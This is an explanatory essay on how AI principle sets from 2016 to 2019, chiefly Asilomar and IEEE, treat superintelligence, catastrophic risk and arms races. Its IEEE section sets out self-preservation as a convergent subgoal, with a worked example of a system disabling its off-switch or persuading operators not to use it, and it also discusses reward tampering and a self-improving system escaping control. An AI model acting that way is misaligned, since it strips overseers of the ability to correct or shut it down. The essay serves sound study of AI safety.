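# Superintelligence, catastrophic risk and arms races in non-governmental AI principles, 2016–2019

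## The principle sets of 2016–2019 and the terms they used

Between 2016 and 2019, research institutes, professional societies, companies, trade unions and campaign groups published dozens of lists of principles for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the principles concern problems that AI systems were already causing or seemed about to cause, such as biased decisions about people and the loss of privacy and jobs. Some lists also covered machines far more intelligent than people, AI systems that improve themselves, society-wide disasters, and rivalry between developers that could tempt them to neglect safety. Others made only a general call for care or did not mention these dangers.

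### What a principle set is

A principle set is a published list of general commitments or recommendations on how people should develop or use AI. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 such sets. They included only lists of separate items that the issuer announced as a statement of its values and attitudes, and left out technical standards and the traditional principles of robotics. A typical item is one sentence long. The sixth item in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), for example, is that AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate.

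Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Private companies and government agencies each issued a little over a fifth. The other issuers included universities, scientific societies, non-profit organisations and one federation of trade unions. Jobin and colleagues interpreted this activity partly as a response to public fears about jobs, misuse and bias. They also thought it showed that the issuers had a strong interest in shaping the ethics of AI to fit their own priorities.

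Ten sets, in order of first publication, cover most of that range outside government:

- September 2016: the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, named its founders as Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. There were eight tenets, according to McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016).
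- December 2016, December 2017 and March 2019: three versions of a long report from the engineers' organisation IEEE. More than a hundred contributors worked on the first, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), as a draft for public comment. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* gives the date of the second draft, and CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019) that of the finished edition.
- January 2017: the 23 Asilomar principles, which came out of a conference in California that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had convened. The institute's own page bears the date 11 August 2017, but CSER (2017), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was already describing the principles on 31 January.
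- 2017: the Principles for Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability, from the US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (USACM), a society of computer scientists.
- 2017: the Top 10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence, from UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, which offered them to shop stewards and workers as a set of demands.
- 2017: the AI Policy Principles of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies.
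- April 2018: the Charter of OpenAI, a developer that then described itself as a non-profit research company. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on it on 10 April. The company has since added a newer list, which Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published in April 2026.
- 2018: AI at Google: Our Principles, the company's rules for its own work.
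- December 2018: the Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). More than 500 citizens, experts and other participants had taken part in its workshops, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*.
- May 2019: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, fifteen items on research, use and governance.

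IEEE's report fits the definition least well. It is more than a hundred pages long, and Zeng and colleagues counted only its chapter of general principles as a principle set. The report discusses very advanced AI in a separate chapter, so IEEE's "principles" deal with superintelligence only if a reader counts that chapter too.

### Legal force, and what "non-governmental" covers

None of the ten was legally binding. IEEE let organisations and individuals choose which parts of its report, if any, to adopt, and hoped that some of the content would be used in technical standards, which are also normally voluntary. The Université de Montréal described its principles as ethical principles that could be translated into political language and interpreted legally. Jobin and colleagues cite critics who suspected that companies favoured such "soft-policy" as a way to avoid regulation altogether.

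The sets differ in how far anyone could hold their issuers to them. Google and OpenAI wrote mainly about their own conduct, so staff, customers and journalists could compare what each company promised with what it did. The Future of Life Institute and the Université de Montréal addressed developers and governments in general, most of whom had not promised to follow the principles.

A set of principles is non-governmental if a body other than a state or an organisation of states wrote and issued it. This definition excludes the AI code that a British House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 and the principles that Japan's communications ministry drew up. It includes sets from companies as well as charities, though the line between the two is blurred. Zeng and colleagues grouped ITI, whose members are companies, with the academic and non-profit issuers, and put OpenAI with industry.

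The Beijing set is a borderline case of non-governmental principles. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which led the release, has the backing of China's Ministry of Science and Technology and of the city government, according to Packt Hub's *Following EU, China releases AI Principles*. Yi Zeng, who led the drafting and was first author of the 2018 survey, worked at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. But no ministry issued the text. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) named as joint issuers the academy, two universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The ministry published separate governance principles the same year, which MERICS, a German research institute on China, calls the most official formulation of the Chinese approach. The Beijing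 set is therefore accurately described as "state-backed", because it is closer to government than the other nine sets but is not government policy.

The same test, applied strictly, would raise a smaller question about the Montréal declaration, because the university unveiled it in collaboration with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding body (Mila, *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). But the university started the project and ran the public workshops, and public funders commonly help with university projects, so the declaration can still count as non-governmental.

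### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that performs about as well as humans across intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess. A single system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and then learn to plan its deliveries, each about as well as a competent employee, would come much closer. Issuers differ on how capable a system must be, and both of OpenAI's definitions require it to surpass people rather than just match them. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans".

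The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, the level beyond AGI, as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. A single system that did better physics than the best physicists and was also a better lawyer, strategist and negotiator than any living person would qualify. Superintelligence differs from AGI in degree, but it changes the problem of control because people, who can usually check the work of an equal, may have no way to check the work of a far superior mind. The Asilomar principles use the term without defining it, while IEEE refers readers to Bostrom.

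In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or its successors, and each improvement helps produce the next. For example, a system might discover how to train its successor at half the cost, and the more capable successor might then find a larger saving for the generation after it. A spelling checker that learns from its users' corrections does not qualify, because better spelling does not improve its ability to learn. The worry is that if the gains compound, a system's abilities could grow faster than people can test them.

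A related phrase, "capability caution", is the title of the nineteenth Asilomar principle, which is to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what future AI can do. A government would be making such an assumption if it based its AI policy on the premise that no machine will ever match a human scientist.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of whole societies, such as an AI-assisted attack that shut down power and payments across a continent for months. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for example through a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Every existential risk is also catastrophic, but humanity could recover from most catastrophes, including such an attack.

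The Future of Life Institute ties its provision on such risks to their expected impact, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its harm. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of an event that kills all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 800,000 deaths, more than the certain loss of a city of half a million. Someone can therefore think a disaster very unlikely and still want to prepare for it. The weakness of this reasoning is that nobody has a reliable method for choosing between that probability and one in ten million, which would reduce the expected toll to 800.

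"Race" has two senses in these documents. A weapons race is competition between states or armed forces to acquire AI weapons, as when one army buys drones that select their own targets because a neighbouring army has ordered some. UNI Global Union's tenth principle, "Ban AI arms race", refers to this kind of race. ISSA's *Ethical artificial intelligence* summarises the principle as a call to ban lethal autonomous weapons, including cyber warfare. A development race is competition between AI developers that tempts them to cut safety work, as when one laboratory drops three months of testing because a rival is about to release a similar system, even if neither product has any military use. To address this danger, OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first.

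The two kinds of race can overlap, since armies buy from developers, but the remedies differ. A treaty against autonomous weapons would not slow two companies racing to release an AI assistant. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless filed the Asilomar provisions on both kinds of race under a single topic, "collaboration". They also warned that keyword searches pick up "race" in lists of grounds for discrimination, and "self-improvement" in the code of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, where it is a duty of human researchers.

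### Why these ideas were in the air

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought much of this vocabulary to a wide public. Bostrom argued that a machine of roughly human ability might come to far surpass it, perhaps quickly, and that its goals would not necessarily match human ones just because people had built it. If they did not match, people might not get a second chance to correct them. He also proposed the common good principle, a norm that superintelligence should be developed only for all humanity and in line with widely shared ideals. IEEE's committee on advanced AI cited the book and urged developers to adopt the norm.

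Two open letters followed in 2015, both through the Future of Life Institute. In January, after a conference in Puerto Rico, AI researchers and others called for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. In July, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and warned that a global arms race would follow if any major military power pressed ahead with them. The Asilomar meeting was a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference, as CSER notes, and its participants took up the subjects of both letters.

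Other issuers had more immediate reasons to write. Chatila (2017), in *IEEE Global Initiative Aims to Advance Ethical Design of AI*, introduced IEEE's project by citing algorithms that collect personal data without consent, systems that evaluate people, robots that influence the emotions of vulnerable users, and the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons. His opening does not mention superintelligence, although the report he was introducing has a chapter on it. Concerns about jobs and opaque algorithms gave a trade union or a society of computer scientists enough reason to publish, and neither needed a view on Bostrom's argument.

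### Three positions on extreme risks

The organizations took three broad positions on extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute, IEEE, OpenAI and the Beijing academy named them, writing about AGI, superintelligence or both. The Université de Montréal asked for general caution, wanting everyone involved in AI development to anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible, but did not single out very advanced systems. Others left extreme risks out, including USACM, whose principles were devoted to the transparency and accountability of algorithms.

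An issuer could take different positions on different risks. UNI Global Union wanted to ban an AI arms race, but a weapons ban does not address whether a self-improving system would stay under control. An omission also does not prove that the issuer thought a risk unreal. Zeng and colleagues, who wanted more issuers to plan for AGI and superintelligence, acknowledged that a set of principles may omit a topic because its drafters chose a different emphasis.

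## The Asilomar principles on superintelligence and catastrophic risk

The last five of the 23 Asilomar principles appear under the heading "Longer-term Issues". They cover capability caution (19), importance (20), risks (21), recursive self-improvement (22) and the common good (23). Two earlier principles cover the related topics of development races (5) and weapons races (18).

### The case for covering extreme risks

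In 2017 Ariel Conn, a writer for the Future of Life Institute, interviewed researchers about individual principles. Most of them had signed the list. They argued for covering extreme risks on the grounds that nobody knows how capable AI can become. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, reported that some experts expected human-level or superhuman AI within a couple of decades, while others thought that nobody would ever build it. She argued that until there is evidence of what AI can achieve, it is safer to plan as if it had no upper limit. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told her that cryptographers already prepare for the worst case in this way. People would still be well placed if AI turned out to be less capable.

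*Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) quoted Bart Selman of Cornell University, who was certain only that the risk was not zero. Because the consequences could be very large, he thought that some AI researchers, though not all, should take the problem seriously even if superhuman AI was far off or might never arrive.

Preparation also has to come early. People have usually made technologies safer by learning from accidents, but Conn argued that catastrophic and existential risks leave no room for such errors. Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explained that errors were likely because people are bad at specifying objectives and constraints for AI systems, so the systems often find solutions their designers did not have in mind. A cleaning robot designed to leave no visible mess might sweep dirt under the carpet. Such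 a mistake is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that could outplan its designers might do far more damage before anyone corrected it.

Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) wrote *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* for the Federation of German Scientists, which grew out of physicists' warnings about nuclear arms in 1957. They criticized the principles harshly but agreed that the matter was urgent. They thought that AI could become a fundamental threat to humanity, and that governments must act before a dangerous development becomes irreversible.

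Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the institute's founders, told Gizmodo that the AI systems of 2017 would not "go rogue", but that it would be naive to expect the world to stay fundamentally the same once machines matched the smartest humans. He said that how seriously people take AI's risks has to scale with how capable it is. That idea suits a general principle better than a detailed rule, because the drafters could state it without knowing what future systems would look like.

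### How the conference chose its principles

The organisers prepared the list before the Asilomar meeting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and condensed the list by looking for overlaps. They revised the draft significantly after surveying the attendees. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, compared the result to a meta-analysis. Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, records that Lin signed partly because the institute had consolidated earlier proposals, including those from Stanford, IEEE and the White House, instead of starting again.

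At the conference, small groups discussed the draft. They improved some principles, added several new ones and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported.

The Future of Life Institute's account does not specify which principles the groups added, reworded or dropped. Gizmodo reported that discussions were often contentious, but did not link any dispute to the provisions on superintelligence. Confidentiality may explain some of these gaps, because the institute held the meeting under what it called a "FrieNDA", a pun on non-disclosure agreement, and posted talks only with the speaker's approval. Neither account shows whether an earlier version of principle 22 listed specific safety measures, or whether someone proposed a ban on superintelligence that fell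 short of 90 per cent support.

The number of people behind that 90 per cent is also uncertain. Gizmodo wrote of "dozens of experts". Bartosch and colleagues give almost 1,000 participants, and *Getting democracy wrong*, a critical study by the Canadian researchers Blue and Hogan (2024), gives more than 1,000. The higher figures seem too large for an invitation-only workshop. Bartosch and colleagues also report that more than 1,000 AI scientists signed the principles within six weeks, so the number of signatories may have been mistaken for the number of participants.

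People who had not attended could also sign. GeekWire named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the early signatories, and the counter on the institute's page now shows 5,720 signatures. People signed the whole list, so a signature is weak evidence of support for any one item. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, signed although he did not think the document perfect. He said in *Toby Walsh Interview* (Conn, 2017) that it had perhaps too many principles, some of which applied to all of science. He preferred a few general ones, which would be more likely to still apply in 50 or 200 years.

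A 90 per cent threshold favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. The interviews contain clear examples, beginning with principle 19.

### Principle 19: capability caution

Principle 19 concerns beliefs about AI. Since experts do not agree, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The principle does not cover conduct, so a company could build a dangerous system without breaking it if the company had kept an open mind about what AI might one day do. "We" could mean the signatories, all AI researchers or anyone who makes plans that depend on AI. The principle applies for as long as there is no consensus, but the institute did not say whose agreement would count, or how confident an assumption must be to count as "strong". A ministry that ruled out human-level AI by 2050 would break the principle, but one that put the chance at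 5 per cent and prepared for it would probably comply.

Several readers have taken the principle to mean more than this. Conn advised assuming that there are no upper limits, which goes beyond leaving the question open because it gives planners a specific answer to prepare for. Gizmodo went further and told its readers never to underestimate the power of artificial superintelligence, as if its arrival were settled, although the principle contains no forecast or date.

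Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, nevertheless thought the sentence implied a forecast. He agreed with it, because as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind, but it bothered him because it seemed to suggest that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He thought this would distract people from nearer problems. He worried more about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people, than about a system deciding to do so on its own.

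Yampolskiy's worst-case argument comes closest in the interviews to answering Weld's objection, but it does not fully answer it. It assumes that unnecessary preparation does little harm, whereas Weld objected that it uses up attention. The comparison with cryptography is also inexact. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a code works, but they also assume that the attacker's computing power is limited, because otherwise most practical codes would be breakable. Preparing for an AI system with no limits would be much harder. Weld, however, gave no evidence that concern about advanced AI had taken resources away from work on jobs or terrorism.

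Yampolskiy supported the principle as a warning, but two IBM researchers supported it for reasons unrelated to danger. Guruduth Banavar saw it as encouragement, because he did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could be. Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to what people could achieve with AI systems that supported human intelligence.

The wording has also caused a misreading. A bilingual handout of the Future of Life Institute's principles, on the computer science website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, includes a Chinese version of principle 19. Translated back into English, it says that we should avoid excessively high assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities, but that there is no consensus on this point yet. This reverses the English principle, which mainly cautions against setting the limit too low with too much confidence. It also turns the lack of consensus,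 which is the reason for the English principle, into a doubt about it.

The English sentence is easy to misread, because "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" could mean assuming that the limits are very high. The institute's page links to a Chinese version of the principles, which the handout may have copied. The mistake could have started in either one.

### Principle 20: importance

Principle 20 calls for planning for and managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", because it could profoundly change the history of life on Earth. The principle concerns conduct but doesn't assign the work to anyone, so governments, companies and universities could each agree that more should be done without taking it on themselves. It also doesn't define "advanced", set a starting date or specify how much care would be enough.

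Yampolskiy thought it was impossible to over-prepare for human-level AI, which he expected to be the most consequential event in human history. That view makes the word "commensurate" almost meaningless. Other supporters held milder views. Conn (2017), in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, quoted Selman's suggestion that scientists, though perhaps not everyone on Earth, should discuss the issue and work out safety guidelines. Banavar strongly supported the principle but described autonomous AI as too far off. He expected people working with AI to transform life on the planet through progress in health, education and the environment.

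Some interviewees disagreed with the restriction to advanced AI. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who directed AI-Austin, believed that profound change would come before AI was advanced, and Stefano Ermon of Stanford University said much the same. Selman pointed out that a system's stupidity can also be dangerous. A self-driving car has no concept of driving, and people who expect it to react like a human driver are surprised when it fails to brake before a crash. He thought this danger called for precautions now because it would fade as machines became smarter, whereas the danger from superhuman systems would grow with their abilities.

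Walsh complained instead that the principle would be equally true of any technology that changes society. He named the steam engine, the internet, social media and fire, and thought that people had failed to plan well for the last three. He did not conclude that the principle was wrong. Once people accept that AI will be groundbreaking, he said, everything that should apply to groundbreaking technologies should apply to AI. His examples partly support the institute's case, because they suggest that societies do not plan for such changes unprompted, but they give less reason to think that a written principle would make societies plan.

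Blue and Hogan recount that in an open letter of March 2023, the institute quoted principle 20, complained that planning and management had fallen short, and called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The principle's wording is general, so someone could have signed the principles in 2017 without supporting such a pause.

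### Principle 21: risks in proportion to expected impact

Principle 21 comes closest to a method for deciding how much effort a risk warrants. Risks from AI systems, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be planned for and mitigated in proportion to their expected impact, or probability times harm. The principle covers small and large risks from any AI system, advanced or not. As with principle 20, the institute did not say who must do the planning. It also did not say who should estimate the probabilities, or whether harm means deaths, money, lost freedom or some combination.

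Lin agreed with the principle in general but thought that "commensurate" could lead to different conclusions. Suppose one AI risk has a one-in-two chance of killing 10,000 people, and another has a 0.000001 per cent chance, the figure Lin used, of killing everyone alive. The first is the greater worry if we consider only probability, and the second if we consider only damage. Multiplying probability by deaths gives an expected toll of 5,000 for the first and, in a world of eight billion people, 80 for the second.

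Lin feared that in such calculations the enormous harm would always "break the math" and make a very remote danger look urgent. With his own figure, that happens only if the calculation includes everyone who might live in future, not just people now alive. If those future people numbered a million times today's population, the same tiny probability would give an expected loss of 80 million lives. The principle's mention of existential risk suggests that humanity's future should count for something, since existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The principle does not specify how much it should count, which is perhaps its most important omission.

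Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studied the safety of advanced AI, objected to making effort proportional to a risk's expected impact. He said effort should instead follow how useful it is expected to be, because people can make little progress on some large risks. For example, the same budget might reduce an expected toll of 800,000 deaths by 0.01%, saving 80 lives on average, or an expected toll of 10,000 by half, saving 5,000. Under a literal reading of principle 21, the larger risk should still get most of the money.

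Soares also found the principle too vague because it mentions existential risk without explaining why AI would pose one. He proposed a replacement with "more teeth". Its premise was that machines able to learn and plan across many real-world domains at least as well as humans could cause enormous accidents worldwide if people mishandled their development. He therefore wanted developers to take extraordinary care and build enough trust between research groups that nobody felt pressure to rush. Soares's version is clearer about the danger and who should respond, but it would probably have been harder to pass. An attendee who thought such machines impossible could accept a rule about proportion more easily than a statement that they would be dangerous.

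Weld endorsed principle 21 but was again uneasy about what he took to be its premise, that AI has a significant probability of posing an existential risk. The principle does not depend on that premise, because even a small probability of catastrophe can be enough to justify precautions. His stronger point was that the immediate risk depends less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy, its power to act and the constraints on its behaviour. He noted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, could not hurt anyone, while a much less intelligent automated system lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. He wanted more work on AI that can explain what it has learned, which people would need long before general AI arrived and also if it did. Principle 21 leaves room for that work, since it applies to AI systems of every kind.

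The principle on catastrophic risk leaves less room for refusing to build something, because its stated response is planning and mitigation, however large the expected impact. Soares noted that it does not include the claim that people should avoid actions with appreciable existential risk whenever possible. Bartosch and colleagues based their criticism of the whole list on a similar point. They wanted the precautionary principle, under which people take protective measures against a serious danger before it arrives, even if they cannot predict it exactly. They argued that developers and governments must complete every necessary step before anyone creates AI with a general ability to learn and develop, so that it cannot endanger people "in any form, at any time, under any circumstances".

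No technology has met such a high standard. Preventing nuclear war, one of the models that Bartosch and colleagues offer, has relied on states keeping the ability to destroy each other. But they do identify a choice that the Asilomar participants left open, whether some risks are too large to manage with proportionate effort and call for stopping instead.

### Principle 22: recursive self-improvement

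Principle 22 covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. A program that copies itself onto thousands of servers, for example, would increase in quantity. The principle applies once rapid growth is possible, so developers should have safeguards in place before any growth begins.

Read literally, the word "designed" limits the principle to systems intended to copy or improve themselves, leaving out any that learn to do so without their developers intending it. It is also unclear whether the principle covers a laboratory where staff use one AI system to help build the next, a question that became practical in the 2020s.

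Developers may build self-improving systems under this principle if they apply "strict safety and control measures". The institute did not list the measures or say who would check them. A company could satisfy the wording with an internal review that it considered strict, while a critic might expect an isolated computer, outside inspectors and a tested way to shut the system down. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute (2017), Yampolskiy named several problems that researchers would have to solve to have any chance of success, including wire-heading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task; boxing, or confining a system so that it cannot affect the outside world; and utility function security, or protecting a system's goals from alteration. If these problems were unsolved, developers had no established set of adequate measures to adopt.

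Bartosch and colleagues gave a reason why strict control might fail altogether. They supposed that a self-improving system would at some point learn faster than people could, even if they worked together, so that people could no longer follow how it was changing. Control and correction would then be impossible. They also asked who could guarantee that such a system would not override the rules made for it. If they are right, the only adequate measure is to stop before that point, which principle 22 does not require. But their supposition is unproven. A developer might make the system wait for approval after each change, or use other software to test new versions, though it was not known whether such methods would work on a system much more intelligent than its testers.

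Participants said little in public about these questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, a page of links for readers who wanted to join the debate, lists articles on principles 19, 20 and 21 but none on 22 or 23. GeekWire quoted principles 22 and 23 in full and said they sounded as if they could inspire science-fiction plots.

### Principle 23: the common good

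The final principle, number 23, has the clearest source, which is Bostrom's common good principle of 2014. IEEE's committee on advanced AI recommended Bostrom's principle in its first draft in December 2016, and the Asilomar participants adopted principle 23 the following month. Principle 23 contains both of Bostrom's conditions in nearly the same words and adds that the benefit must go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

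The institute does not say who put the norm on its list, but there were at least two likely routes. Lin knew of IEEE's proposals and counted them among those the institute had collected. Bostrom was also at Asilomar, and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre he directed, reports that he spoke there about AI control and governance strategy.

The added phrase makes explicit that a government could not justify developing superintelligence by the advantage to its own nation, nor a company by its profits. But it does not limit who may build superintelligence, so a single company could develop it in secret and still claim to comply, on the ground that everyone would eventually benefit. Principle 23 also has no test for which ideals are "widely shared" and no procedure for deciding whether a project serves them. It applies only to superintelligence, which the list does not define,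 so a developer could argue that a human-level system was exempt.

The translation on the Shanghai handout weakens this principle too. It omits the word "only" and the sense of obligation, so the principle no longer restricts developers and merely states that the development of superintelligence is for the benefit of all humanity.

Lin called principle 23 perhaps the most ambitious. He was glad to have it on paper but expected that common values would be hard to find, since every group would recommend its own. He told Gizmodo that people at the conference had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values were. He said a system perfectly aligned with the wrong values could be a terrible technology or even a weapon.

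Blue and Hogan object that the group behind the principles presumed to speak for humanity. They describe an invited circle of technology developers and wealthy backers with a financial interest in AI, and list scholars of AI's present harms, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who neither attended the meeting nor signed the principles. They think the principles advance longtermism, the movement that gives great weight to protecting people in the distant future, and draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing.

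Aguirre had told Gizmodo that the institute hoped to involve many kinds of people while relying on the knowledge of those who build AI. The conference did include economists, lawyers and ethicists, and Lin remembered a talk by the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. Their presence answers the criticism that the expertise was narrow better than the criticism that the public had no say. Blue and Hogan's claim that the principles assume AI will become superintelligent is weaker. Principle 19 begins with the statement that there is no consensus, and principle 23 sets a condition for developing superintelligence without predicting that anyone will. Eighteen of the 23 principles are also outside the long-term heading, including those on privacy, shared prosperity and the explanation of automated decisions in court.

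Lin worried more about enforcement than wording. He told Conn that norms were much better than nothing, but that if they were the main line of defence, people were "in for a rough ride". Gizmodo described a scenario in which a company such as Facebook or Google had a superintelligent system that brought in unprecedented profits but threatened humanity. Such a company might decide that it could tolerate worldwide condemnation, and the Asilomar principles include no penalty for that choice.

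## The IEEE chapter on general and superintelligent AI

IEEE's committee on advanced AI wrote seven pages of advice for the people who build AI systems, whereas the Asilomar participants agreed on single sentences. No other issuer among the ten turned the concern about superintelligence into engineering advice. The chapter appeared in December 2016 in IEEE's first draft, a month before the Asilomar principles. It covers four issues, each with some background and "candidate recommendations" that were still open for public comment. IEEE stated in its summary of the second draft that the committee's recommendations did not represent the organisation's position.

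### Unintended behaviour in capable systems

The committee's first issue was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable. It measured capability by how complex an objective a system can pursue, how independently it can act and how many domains it can act in. A program that reorders a shop's stock ranks low on all three, and an error in its objective might leave the shop with too much milk. The same error in a system that managed a country's food supply could leave cities short of food.

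Many AI systems work by searching for whatever scores highest on an objective function, a formula that rates outcomes. If the formula leaves out something people care about, nothing in it keeps the system from damaging that thing. The committee took three examples of possible failures from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A system might tamper with its own reward signal. It might fail when conditions differ from training, as a driving system trained on dry roads might fail on snow. Or it might try harmful actions in order to learn from them.

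The committee also relied on an argument by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro about "convergent instrumental subgoals", which are intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal. The committee's two examples were acquiring resources and self-preservation. Self-preservation might arise without anyone programming it. For example, if a system scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and would certainly finish if left alone, a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off first lowers its expected score to 0.9. Disabling the switch would raise the expected score to 1, so a system that could do this, and that pursued only the score, would do it.

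The committee said such subgoals are likely unless the objective function explicitly discourages them. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.1 for disabling the switch would be enough. But the system could get the same benefit by persuading its operators not to use the switch, which the penalty does not cover, so the designers would have to foresee every way of avoiding shutdown. The argument applies only to systems that plan ahead, understand that people can switch them off and pursue a fixed objective single-mindedly. The works the committee cited for it, from 2008 and 2012, were theoretical.

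The committee recommended that research teams put significantly more effort into safety as capabilities grew. It also asked them to cultivate a "safety mindset", an idea it adapted from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Engineers usually think about how to make a system work, but with this mindset they would also look for ways it could fail or be made to fail, as security specialists do. For example, if a company rewarded an AI system for closing customer complaints, they would check whether it could close them without solving the customers' problems.

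It then gave all AI research teams five goals:

- Contribute to research on known safety problems, such as those that Amodei and colleagues described.
- Make systems transparent, so that operators can understand their reasoning well enough to be sure they will avoid these failures, even if their capabilities suddenly grow or they move from a small test environment to the wider world.
- Build secure environments for testing potentially unsafe systems, including tools for "boxing" them.
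- Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar data or an unexpected jump in their own capabilities.
- Ensure that systems are corrigible, meaning that they let their operators shut them down and modify them, and help with this or at least do not resist.

Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that researchers would have to solve problems close to several of these goals, including boxing and tampering with rewards. The committee was therefore more specific than the Asilomar participants about what safety work consists of, but it could not offer finished methods. That lack matters most for corrigibility, which the committee told teams to "ensure". The 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues that the term comes from had presented corrigibility as an unsolved problem.

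Transparency may have a limit too. Emil Vlad, an engineer whose comments on the second draft are in IEEE's collected feedback, pointed out that people want advanced AI for problems too complex for any human team, and he thought its solutions might be just as incomprehensible. Vlad was commenting on other chapters, but his objection also applies here. The committee asked only for enough understanding to rule out particular failures, but nobody had shown that researchers could achieve even that for a system much more capable than they were.

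### Why safety is hard to add late

The committee's second issue was that developers may find it difficult to add safety to a system they have already built. Some types of AI are probably much easier than others to align, or bring into line with their operators' interests. The committee compared AI systems that developers produce by brute force to brains, which natural selection produced by keeping small changes that worked. Brains are hard to understand, and rebuilding one so that people could trust it with great resources and unchecked power would be "quite an engineering feat". Brute-force AI systems might be just as hard to align. At the other extreme would be perfectly rational and understandable systems. The committee expected real systems to fall in between, shaped partly by human designers and partly by trial and error.

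The chapter's main analogy was with the programming language C. A program has to know where a piece of text ends. The designers of C marked the end with a zero instead of storing the text's length in front of it, which saved memory and seemed more elegant. But a program that copies such text can easily run past the space set aside for it. If it reserves 16 bytes for a name and someone enters 40 characters, the excess may overwrite adjacent memory, and an attacker can choose those characters to take control of the program. This is a buffer overflow, which the committee called one of the most common and damaging types of software vulnerability. It thought the designers could perhaps have avoided the problem by considering security from the beginning.

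The analogy supports the point that an early choice, made for good reasons, can create a danger that lasts for decades because so much later work depends on it. It matches the remedy less closely. Storing the length would have made it easier to check that text fits, but programmers could still have left out the check. The designers of C also knew of an alternative, whereas AI researchers in 2016 had no reliable way to tell which methods would lead to systems they could align. The committee still asked teams to take great care to choose such a method when they began work on a system they intended to become highly capable.

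The committee's rule of thumb was to make potentially dangerous systems "safe by design", so that they should need no outside restraints if everything goes according to plan. Its example of a system that is not safe by design was one that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators but cannot do so because its developers have restricted its actions. Such a system would become dangerous if the restriction failed. The committee said developers should still use boxes, monitors, limits on actions and tripwires (alarms that go off when a system does something forbidden), but only as fail-safes.

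The IEEE chapter's standard is stricter than the "strict safety and control measures" of Asilomar principle 22, which a developer could satisfy with restraints alone. It is stricter because a restraint has to withstand every workaround a system can devise, and a more capable system can devise more of them. But a safe design is harder to verify than a restraint. A team might wrongly believe that its system had no incentive to manipulate anyone, and the fail-safes would then become the main defence.

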